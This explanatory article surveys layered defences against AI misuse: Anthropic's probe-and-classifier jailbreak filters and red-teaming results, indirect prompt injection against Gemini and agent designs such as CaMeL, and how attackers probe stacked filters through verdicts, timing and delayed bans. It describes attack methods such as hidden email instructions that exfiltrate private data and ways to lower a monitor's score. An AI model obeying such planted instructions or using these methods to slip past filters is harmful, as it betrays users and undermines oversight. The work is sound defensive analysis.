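They also report a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this, because a newer main classifier had already reduced the computing by a factor of three. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the whole system would add about 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4.

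### Why the two scores work better together

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system doesn't discard the probe's score. It combines the two scores in a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both are scores before conversion into probabilities, so they can be negative, and zero means a probability of 50%.

Averaging two imperfect scores improves accuracy more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors in both scores have the same variance (average squared size) and a correlation of r, averaging the scores multiplies that variance by (1 + r)/2. This removes only 5% of the variance when r is 0.9, but 30% when r is 0.4.

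Anthropic's probe is also accurate by itself. In about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks got past it. It did better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the main classifier. Combining the probe with the main classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, but combining the two classifiers gained little. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data itself, which slightly favours the combinations. However, equal weights for the probe and the main classifier did nearly as well.

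To explain the difference, Cunningham and colleagues measured the *Spearman correlation* between the scores. This compares how two classifiers rank the attacks from least to most suspicious, and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. It was lower for the probe and the main classifier than for the two separate classifiers. This is consistent with the difference, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula requires the correlation between misses instead. Two classifiers can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few, and an adaptive attacker will look for those. The lower success rate of attacks on the combination is more direct evidence.

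The probe and the classifiers learned from the same examples, so the difference probably comes from what they examine. Claude has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer, so its activations may reflect the request's meaning even when a smaller model reading the text misses it. But the probe can only add up what Claude has already calculated, whereas Anthropic trained the separate classifier specifically to recognise harmful exchanges.

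Anthropic also argues that Claude's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious and cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers got past monitors of this kind. The 7,000 exchanges cannot settle the question, because the people who wrote them were probably not trying to fool a probe.

As with SpamAssassin's points, an attacker can beat this weighted sum by lowering the classifier's score far enough, even if the probe's score stays the same. An any-layer rule would let the probe block the exchange by itself. But it would also block harmless exchanges that only the probe flags, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

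An attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough never faces the main classifier. As with Cylance's exception for games, improving the main classifier does nothing against these attacks. Anthropic limits them by setting a low threshold for escalation. The probe escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally refused. The probe also keeps scoring throughout the answer, so an attacker has to keep the score low until the end.

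### How the complete system performed

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the filters, with computing relative to the first generation.

| Version | Computing | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
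| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find its one high-risk jailbreak, and none of them found a universal one. In 198,000 queries, they would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks at the first generation's rate and 1.7 at the two-classifier cascade's rate. One is much better than 3.7 but hardly different from 1.7. The test conditions also changed, since the filters guarded different Claude models and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions for the last two versions. The reduction in computing is much better established than any gain in robustness over the earlier cascade.

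Red-teamers in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system could therefore partly reflect who was attacking it.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the first-generation version that was compared with the later ones, which refused 0.073% of exchanges. Both intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. All these rates are low enough for a commercial service. At 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of every million exchanges.

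### The filters in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now present such filters as part of a larger set of safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists real-time classifiers together with offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response. The other measures can't always stop the first harmful answer, but they can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working, much as Microsoft's sandbox protected the later targets of Bad Rabbit.

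OpenAI has moved towards similar layers. Cunningham and colleagues describe its earlier filters for biological risks as also being a cascade, but the first stage only checked whether a conversation was about biology. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had added activation-based classifiers to detect cyberattacks with GPT-5.6. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the company worked more on the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

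The share of attacks that got past the model's refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, before any check by a separate classifier. OpenAI measured these figures itself, on its own set of attacks. Its system card mentions both repeat tests with earlier jailbreaks and new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds are more relevant to an adaptive attacker, who has no reason to repeat an attack that OpenAI has already fixed.

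Cybersecurity is harder to filter than chemical weapons because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. Anthropic describes the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, as having a "safety margin" of mostly legitimate requests that are blocked to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger than for earlier models, accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer misses.

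The system can reduce the effect of those false positives. According to Anthropic's system card, when the classifiers detect a cyber request, Fable 5 falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only the help the older model would give. The fallback works for risks that depend on the newest model's abilities, but not for requests that the older model should also refuse.

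When Anthropic first deployed the weapons classifiers in May 2025, it allowed vetted organisations to use models without them. An attacker can't trigger this exception by writing a prompt that resembles legitimate research, whereas Skylight triggered Cylance's exception with text from a game. An attacker could still use stolen credentials, and Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked ones.

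A much larger gap was in the filters' coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The red-teaming results for the filters therefore do not apply to those exchanges.

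Automation has since changed how the red-teaming hours should be interpreted. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who had attacked its biological classifiers for bounties between April and September. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers in regular use. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes took weeks to months.

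Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before others do, and to test each new version of the filters within days. But an attacker with a similar tool would not need the weeks or months that people needed. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It plans to publish more about the automated attacks. Whether an outsider could carry out such attacks depends largely on how many queries they took, because someone using ordinary accounts would have to send those queries to Anthropic while it monitored the traffic.

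## Google's classifiers and fixed rules against prompt injection

In Anthropic's tests, the attackers typed their own prompts. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker instead hides instructions in an email, web page or document that a user's AI assistant will later read. If the assistant obeys them, it may harm the user by doing something they never asked for, such as forwarding their private emails to the attacker.

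Language models are prone to prompt injection because they receive the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens. A developer can make a database treat a customer's input purely as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that a language model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token. His example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it. He argues that developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely.

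### Gemini's layers

Google's Gemini models work inside Gmail, Docs and Calendar, where strangers write much of the text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes the following layers.

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Teaches Gemini to ignore planted instructions | Learned |
| Content classifiers | Look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and remove the affected content | Learned |
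| Security reminders | Add text telling Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other instructions | Fixed text, but Gemini has to follow it |
| Image and link rules | Never load external images, and remove links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers unsafe | Fixed rule for images, reputation check for links |
| User confirmation | Asks the user before risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event | Fixed rule, but the user decides |

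Google also notifies users when it has stopped an attack, though the notification itself doesn't block anything. The image rule matters because an image's address can contain stolen data, and loading the image sends that data to the server that hosts it.

Each blocking layer can stop an attack on its own, much as under an any-layer rule. Google gives no miss rates or false positive rates for these layers. The only percentage in its account is the claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which does not measure prompt injection.

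Some evidence from outside Google suggests that reminders achieve little on their own. *CapLite* (2026) tested a simple version, repeating the user's request, on eight small language models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 16.9% to 13.0%, while the amount of text the models processed more than doubled. Google's reminders may work better because they are more specific and Gemini is a larger model.

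### Stealing a passport number

A month before Google described these layers, Google DeepMind published tests of the underlying model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used invented conversations in which a user mentioned private information, such as a passport number, and then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that the attacker had written. The attack succeeded if Gemini correctly called a function that sent the information to the attacker.

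The attacker did not know what the user had said earlier, so the same planted text had to work in many conversations. The researchers measured its success on 500 conversations that they had not used to develop it. They ran three automated searches for effective text. One used only Gemini's responses, while the other two also used the probability that Gemini would make the harmful call. The searches ran without rate limits or monitoring.

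In every setting, at least one search found text that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of conversations. The search that used only responses came close to 100% in nearly all settings. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to develop.

Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Four changed what the model received:

- examples of prompt injection
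- markers around untrusted text
- a paraphrase of that text by another model
- a warning, placed after the text, not to reveal private information.

The other four were designed to detect attacks. One flagged improbable sequences of words, and another prompted Gemini to review its own response. A third compared the response with the untrusted text, and the last compared it with the user's request alone.

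The researchers first tested the defences with texts developed against the undefended model. The warning worked well, but the other three changes to the prompt helped only slightly. The filter for improbable words had a false positive rate of 1%, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

They then repeated the searches with each defence in place. In 16 of the 24 combinations of search and defence, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defence disrupted the search without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image defences. An attacker can use whichever text works better, so the higher of the two success rates matters to the defender.

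### What adversarial training added

For Gemini 2.5, Google collected thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the planted instructions, and added these examples to the training data. The examples included attacks through the email function but none through the calendar function, so the calendar tests show how well the training carries over to a new tool. The table gives the success rates of attacks adapted to each model.

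| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses responses only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Uses probabilities, writes ordinary prose | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Uses probabilities, adds random text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is 47 percentage points. With the most successful search, the rate fell by almost half for email but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. That search needed fewer queries against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0, with 2,160 for each function.

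The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, and they suspect this offset some of the training's benefit.

The researchers also ran 1,799 prompts containing text developed against Gemini 2.0. These prompts succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had not also tested it with adapted attacks.

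Combining the warning with the training worked better than either defence alone. In the calendar test, the strongest search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. If each defence had cut the success rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been 10.2%. The training may have made Gemini more likely to follow such warnings, but a more capable model might also follow them better without special training.

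The warning also discourages Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to, for example with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works better in their simple test, which involves a single harmful function call, than it would against more complicated attacks. The warning in effect limits what Gemini may do, but Gemini can still disobey it.

### Limits that don't depend on the attacker's text

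Most of these defences depend on how a model interprets text that the attacker wrote, so their failures are likely to be correlated. An email that looks like routine business may mislead the content classifier, Gemini itself and any model that reviews its response. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email that reads like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring and asks the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI reports that filters on incoming text usually miss such well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

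The detector that compares the response only with the user's request is a partial exception, since it never receives the attacker's email. It can still fail if the harmful action looks like a plausible way to carry out the request.

A rule enforced by ordinary software avoids the problem. Suppose an assistant can send emails only to addresses that the user has typed. The software compares the recipient with a list, and no wording in an incoming email changes the result. If m is the share of attacks that get past every detector, and a is the share of those whose goal the rule permits, the share that does harm is

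m × a.

If a fixed rule permits none of the attackers' goals, no attack succeeds even when every detector fails. The rule caps the rate of successful attacks however badly the detectors perform, whereas Cylance's exception for games set a minimum miss rate that better detectors could not lower. But a rule protects only against the harmful actions it covers. If the assistant cannot send emails but can edit a shared document, attackers will try to leak data through the document.

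The NCSC article recommends putting more effort into such limits than into keeping malicious content away from the model. It cites the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any function its user would not let the stranger operate.

### CaMeL's fixed plans

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, builds this kind of limit into the assistant's design. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It develops an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

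1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request, but not the contents of any email or file. It writes a short program that sets out which actions to take.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted content and returns what the program needs, such as a summary. It cannot take any actions itself.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against security policies.

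If a user asks to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the program finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to that colleague. An instruction hidden in the notes may distort the summary, but it cannot add a second recipient, because the program was written before any model read the notes.

Attackers can still interfere if the program takes an important detail from untrusted text. When a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in the notes, an attacker can redirect the report by changing that address. The security policies cover such cases, for example by blocking an email that contains private data if the recipient is not authorised to read it.

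*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an assistant does office chores while reading content that sometimes contains planted instructions. These are the results for three models against attacks that AutoDojo generated.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
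| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% for an early version. The drop in completed tasks depends heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on another set of tasks, in which a central assistant delegates work to specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

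Most of the failures happened because the privileged model fixes its plan before it has any data. An ordinary assistant can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with and without its security policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks than without them. When they were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. The fixed plan therefore provides only part of the protection, and the rest depends on policies that somebody has to write for each tool.

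Fixed limits can also fail when one protected system passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of assistants, each protected by CaMeL, in which one assistant included a summary of database records in an instruction to another. The second assistant's privileged model then received the attacker's text in that summary as though its user had written it. Across five models and a multi-assistant version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and all the remaining successes came from such handovers. When the researchers made the assistants pass instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded.

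One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it complete fewer tasks without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition succeeded in attacking every leading model tested. The results for Gemini 2.5 call for the same caution, because it resisted old attacks much better than adapted ones. CaMeL's advantage over a well-trained model is protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a fixed benchmark cannot measure.

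### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Fixed limits work only for harmful actions that somebody can specify in advance. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a bill, and an attacker has replaced the account number on it. Fixed limits do not catch this, because the user asked for the payment and the account number should come from the bill. CaMeL's designers do not count this kind of case among the attacks it should stop. Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems all had trouble with it, and suggest that it is a limit of the whole approach. A detector or a person has to judge whether the bill is genuine.

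Some tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in the text it reads. One AgentDojo task, for example, asks it to read a file and follow the file's instructions exactly. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL without security policies, its privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. This gave the attacker back the control that CaMeL was designed to remove.

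An attack may also succeed without any action by the assistant. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not check the assistant's replies to the user. A planted sentence can reappear in a summary and persuade the user to forward a file or click a link.

Limits tight enough to be safe also rule out useful work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who proposed several designs with such limits and described them as ways to "explicitly prevent" assistants "from solving arbitrary tasks". Such designs suit an assistant that only books meeting rooms much better than one sold as able to do anything on a computer.

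Asking the user to confirm risky actions is a common compromise. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an assistant read low-risk data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files based on untrusted text, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible. But they warn that people who get too many requests approve them without reading. Gemini uses a rule to determine when to ask for confirmation, but the user must then spot any remaining attack, and can be tired or deceived. Learned detectors can help by removing some attacks before the user has to decide.

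*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. The two kinds are likely to fail on different attacks, a property Littlewood and Strigini looked for in a good pair. For example, a detector can flag a suspicious bill that the rules would let the assistant pay, and a rule can block an email that every detector classified as harmless.

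### Detectors and limits in 2026

Google still used both classifiers and fixed rules against prompt injection in April 2026. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists classifiers, instructions to models and further training of Gemini, alongside "deterministic" defences that a central policy engine controls. These defences now include rules about which tools the assistant may use one after another. Such a rule could stop the assistant from sending an email straight after opening a stranger's document.

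Gavish values the deterministic defences partly because Google can change a setting faster than it can retrain a model. But he also includes patterns that block the text of a particular attack. These patterns are heuristics that filter content rather than limit actions, and the NCSC article warns against relying on lists of such patterns because an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways.

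Google also runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each new defence. Microsoft's accounts of Defender lacked this kind of comparison. Gavish reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledges that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's browser, Atlas, has a mode in which the assistant works without access to the user's accounts, and another that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. In March 2026, OpenAI described a further layer, Safe Url, for attacks that get past the model's training. It checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and if so, either asks the user or blocks the transfer. Safe Url is still a detector and can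 miss things, but it looks for private data leaving the conversation instead of malicious text coming in, so it can still catch a theft when the attacker's email has fooled the model.

The NCSC article adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. It also recommends logging the assistant's failed tool calls, since these may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

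## Combining layers without giving attackers a single oracle

A layered defence usually ends in one verdict, which the attacker can usually see, for example by checking whether an email arrives, a file opens or a chatbot answers. The attacker can therefore treat the whole stack as a single classifier and search for an input that passes. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, expects attackers to get past even a highly accurate machine-learning defence if they probe it often enough.

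A filter that blocks anything gives attackers some sign that it did, but the operator can make each answer less informative, slower to arrive or riskier to request. These measures don't stop an attacker who develops attacks on another system and relies on them transferring to the real one. Against attackers who have to test the real system, how well the measures work depends partly on how the operator combines the layers.

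### What each combination rule blocks

Suppose two layers each score inputs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). An any-layer rule blocks an input if either score reaches 0.8. A weighted-sum rule weights each score by 0.5 and blocks the input if the total reaches 0.6. A third rule uses the same sum but also blocks the input if either score reaches 0.9.

| Layer A | Layer B | Any-layer rule | Weighted sum | Sum with override |
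|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | Blocked | 0.575, passed | Blocked |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Passed | 0.75, blocked | Blocked |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | Blocked | 0.575, passed | Passed |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Passed | 0.45, passed | Passed |

The any-layer rule suits layers that detect different things. If Layer A identifies known malware with near certainty, a low score from Layer B is no reason to let the file through. The weighted sum is better at catching inputs that look moderately suspicious in several ways. The override catches the first two inputs in the table, but it produces more false positives than the sum alone.

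An attacker can beat the weighted sum by getting one layer's score below 0.2, even if the other layer gives the maximum of 1. To beat the any-layer rule, the attacker must get both scores below 0.8.

A plain verdict can reveal different things depending on how the layers are combined. Under the any-layer rule, where one layer is enough to block an input, a small change that gets a passing input blocked must have pushed a layer over its limit. An attacker who changed only a link, and knows that one layer checks links, has in effect tested that layer alone. With a weighted sum, an attacker near the threshold can't tell which layer reacted, but this is a limited obstacle because any change that lowers the total brings the input closer to passing.

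Developers train a stacked ensemble on the layers' scores for inputs with known labels. The layers should not have been trained on these inputs, or they will look more reliable than they are. Anthropic's filters multiply two scores by fixed weights, whereas a stacked ensemble can learn that the meaning of one score depends on another.

For example, Layer A might often raise false alarms about medical questions that Layer B correctly scores as harmless. The ensemble may then learn to pass inputs that score 0.95 on Layer A and 0.2 on Layer B. This reduces false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it also lets an attacker who can lower Layer B's score cancel Layer A's alarm. The Cylance classifier's bias towards a game had a similar effect.

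Developers can limit the damage by letting very strong alarms override the ensemble and by training the ensemble on attacks designed to beat the whole stack. They can also make the ensemble monotonic in the layers' scores, so that a higher score from one layer never turns a block into a pass. The attacker still gets a verdict for each input and can search for inputs with low scores.

### Dividing a false positive budget

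Suppose a service can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. Under an any-layer rule, the operator can stay within this limit by choosing thresholds so that the layers' individual false alarm rates add up to 1%. The combined rate can't exceed that sum, whether or not the false alarms are independent. If overlapping false alarms bring the combined rate below 1%, the operator can lower the thresholds until it reaches 1%.

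How the operator divides the budget can matter as much as adding a layer. The following figures are invented.

| False positives, A | False positives, B | Attacks A misses | Share of those that B also misses | Attacks the stack misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | B not used | 20% | – | 20% |
| 0.75% | 0.25% | 22% | 60% | 13.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 30% | 55% | 16.5% |
| 0.25% | 0.75% | 40% | 52% | 20.8% |

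Giving Layer B a quarter of the budget works best here. Layer A's misses rise by 2 percentage points, but Layer B catches 8.8% of all attacks. An equal split is worse, and giving Layer B three-quarters makes the stack weaker than Layer A alone. Moving part of the budget to another layer helps only if that layer catches more additional attacks than the first layer stops catching.

This calculation uses existing attacks, but adaptive attackers may easily stay under the high threshold that a layer needs when its share of the budget is very small. Developers should therefore repeat the calculation with attacks adapted to each setting. Hardening a layer may also change the best split, because a layer that loses accuracy must allow more false positives to catch the same number of ordinary attacks.

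With a weighted sum, the operator doesn't have to divide the blocking budget among the layers, and can set a single threshold at the score that 1% of harmless inputs reach. In a cascade, a false alarm at an early stage may only send the input to a layer that uses more computing time. Since this blocks nobody, the early stage can flag far more than 1% of harmless inputs. The budget applies only to stages that can refuse an input.

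### How much an answer reveals

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If there are n possible replies, one reply carries at most log₂ n bits.

| Reply | Possible replies | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Passed or blocked | 2 | 1 bit |
| Passed, or blocked for one of three reasons | 4 | 2 bits |
| A score from 0 to 1 in thousandths | 1,001 | about 10 bits |

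A verdict to block or allow an input often gives the attacker less than the maximum of one bit. If a filter blocks 99% of an attacker's test inputs, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the attacker could have predicted most of them. An attacker learns more by testing inputs near the threshold, where the verdict is harder to predict.

An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers needs at least ten tests to learn as much as one score could reveal. Hiding the score also makes the model harder to copy; copying was the danger with Proofpoint's headers.

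The number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to how useful it is to an attacker. In the table, naming the reason for a refusal adds only one bit. But in the earlier three-layer example, knowing which layer had refused cut the search from about a million tries to 300, because the attacker could keep each partial success. A random ten-digit reference number carries about 33 bits but doesn't help the attacker.

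Operators may also reveal information by accident when a filter stops a chatbot's answer partway through, because the attacker can see where it stopped. In a 500-token answer, that position gives the attacker up to 9 bits of information and may point to the passage that triggered the filter. An operator can hide the position by withholding the answer until the filter has checked all of it, but then every user has to wait.

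### What response times reveal

Identical refusal messages do not hide which layer refused an input if the layers take different amounts of time. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a timing leak in which two inputs have different distributions of response times, so somebody who measures the times can work out which input the system received.

Cascades are especially prone to such leaks because they finish sooner on easy cases. Suppose a set of rules takes 5 milliseconds and a deep model takes another 200. A refusal after 5 milliseconds came from the rules, and one after 205 came from the deep model. If an input passes after 205 milliseconds, the rules classified it as doubtful. Similarly, Microsoft Defender holds a suspicious file while it waits for a cloud check, so attackers testing files on their own computers may be able to tell which ones got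 past the device layers without that check.

Internet delays vary, which obscures differences in response time, but an attacker can average out the variation by repeating each test. If the delays have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, one test of each input will usually reveal a gap of 200 milliseconds, while a gap of 5 milliseconds would take about 800 tests of each. For the same reason, adding random delays only makes the attacker run more tests.

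Timing can also help an attacker build a substitute. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) used the response time of a neural network to estimate its depth, the number of stages an input passes through. With that estimate, the researchers narrowed their search for a similar design and built a substitute whose accuracy was within 5% of the original's.

The operator can make every response take as long as the slowest one. If 95% of inputs in the example need 5 milliseconds and the rest need 205, the average is 15 milliseconds. Delaying every response to 205 milliseconds makes the average wait almost 14 times as long, though it requires no extra classification.

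A compromise is to delay only the refusals. Attackers then can't tell which layer refused an input, and most harmless users still get a quick answer. However, the time a passing input takes still shows whether the deep model checked it. The delay matters least in services that are already slow, such as email, where few people would notice an extra 200 milliseconds.

Equal response times may not be enough if an attacker can take finer measurements. *GATEBLEED* (2025) tested a network that stops early when it is confident, which is a small cascade inside one model. The network took essentially the same total time whether or not it stopped early, but the researchers could still tell the two cases apart by how many processor cycles a later instruction took on the chip's built-in AI accelerator. Differences of a few processor cycles are much harder to measure over the internet than a 200-millisecond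 gap.

### Layers that record without blocking

An attacker can't test inputs against a layer that never affects the reply. Such a layer can record suspicious inputs for a later investigation or account ban, but those inputs get through in the meantime.

Online games use such layers against cheating programs, which developers sell to players and update when a game detects them. Riot Games' */dev*, a series of posts by the developers of *League of Legends*, describes the company's anti-cheat system, Vanguard, as a mixture of preventive and detective layers. Vanguard blocks cheating methods where it can, but when a visible block would make the defence too easy for cheat developers to examine, it silently records the cheating and Riot acts later.

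Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, propose a hidden layer for classifiers in general. Their Predict-Detect framework works as follows:

1. The operator ranks the features of the training data by how well they distinguish harmful from harmless inputs, then deals them alternately into two sets, so that each set contains some of the best features.
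2. One set trains a prediction model, which decides every verdict that users see.
3. The other set trains a detection model, whose output stays hidden.
4. The system tracks how often the two models disagree. An attacker can learn from the verdicts how to fool the prediction model, but gets no information about which of the other features matter. Attacks should therefore often fool only one model and cause more disagreement than usual.
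5. If disagreement rises above its normal range, people label a sample of recent inputs. If these show that the prediction model has become less accurate, the operator retrains it.

According to Sethi and Kantardzic, the system detected attacks that older monitoring methods missed, and people had to label fewer than 6% of the inputs on average.

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested the hidden features against simulated attackers who saw only whether the system accepted or rejected their inputs. On five datasets, about 99% of the final attacks fooled a model trained on the features in use, but only between 32% and 67% fooled one trained on the hidden features.

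In these tests, withholding half of the features from the visible model lowered its accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points but made many of the attacks detectable afterwards. It hardly affected how often attacks succeeded, because they also beat a model with all the features at least 98% of the time.

A stricter visible filter can make later detection harder. In a test on distinguishing human mouse movements from those of bots, Sethi and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one that accepted only inputs closely resembling known harmless ones. The strict classifier reduced the attackers' success rate from 99% to 88%. But it also led attackers towards inputs that looked human, so 23% of the attack inputs were close enough to human data to pass a separate check based on that data, compared with 1% with the ordinary classifier.

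On two of the datasets, the hidden model missed about two-thirds of the attacks. An attacker who copies most of a real harmless input may also match the hidden features without knowing that they matter. Because the method divides the features by rank, an attacker with similar training data could reproduce the two sets, then test which one is in use. Dividing the features at random would prevent this.

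A hidden layer may also lose its value the first time the operator acts on it. Silicon Republic's *Valve uses ‘honeypot’ trap to ban 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (2023) reports that Valve added data to its game *Dota 2* that normal play never reads. Some cheating programs read it, which gave Valve very strong evidence against their users. Valve banned 40,000 accounts and announced how it had caught them, so cheat developers knew to avoid that data.

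### Delayed bans

Valve has also long used delay to hide what its anti-cheat system, VAC, can detect. *Goals and methodology*, a copy of older Valve documentation on another website, lists making it hard for cheaters to know whether a cheat "is actively being detected" as one of VAC's goals. VAC marked an account when it found a cheat but enforced the ban a few days later. *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on Valve's developer wiki, describes the delay as variable, usually between a few days and a week. Valve's current guide for game developers, *Anti-Cheat Integration*, covers bans that developers issue themselves and does not mention a delay.

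In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez explains why Riot delays some bans in its shooting game *VALORANT*. If bans were immediate, a cheat developer could change the program, open a new account, see whether it got banned and repeat until the bans stopped. Varying the delay matters because a tester who has not been banned after three days still doesn't know whether the cheat is safe.

To see when a delay helps, suppose the operator takes 10 days to detect each new version of a cheat, and its developer then needs 10 rounds of testing to learn how to avoid detection. Players stop using the cheat once the bans begin.

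| Enforcement | Days the cheat works | Days the developer needs for testing | Share of time the cheat works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate bans | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Five-day delay, one test at a time | 15 | 50 | 23% |
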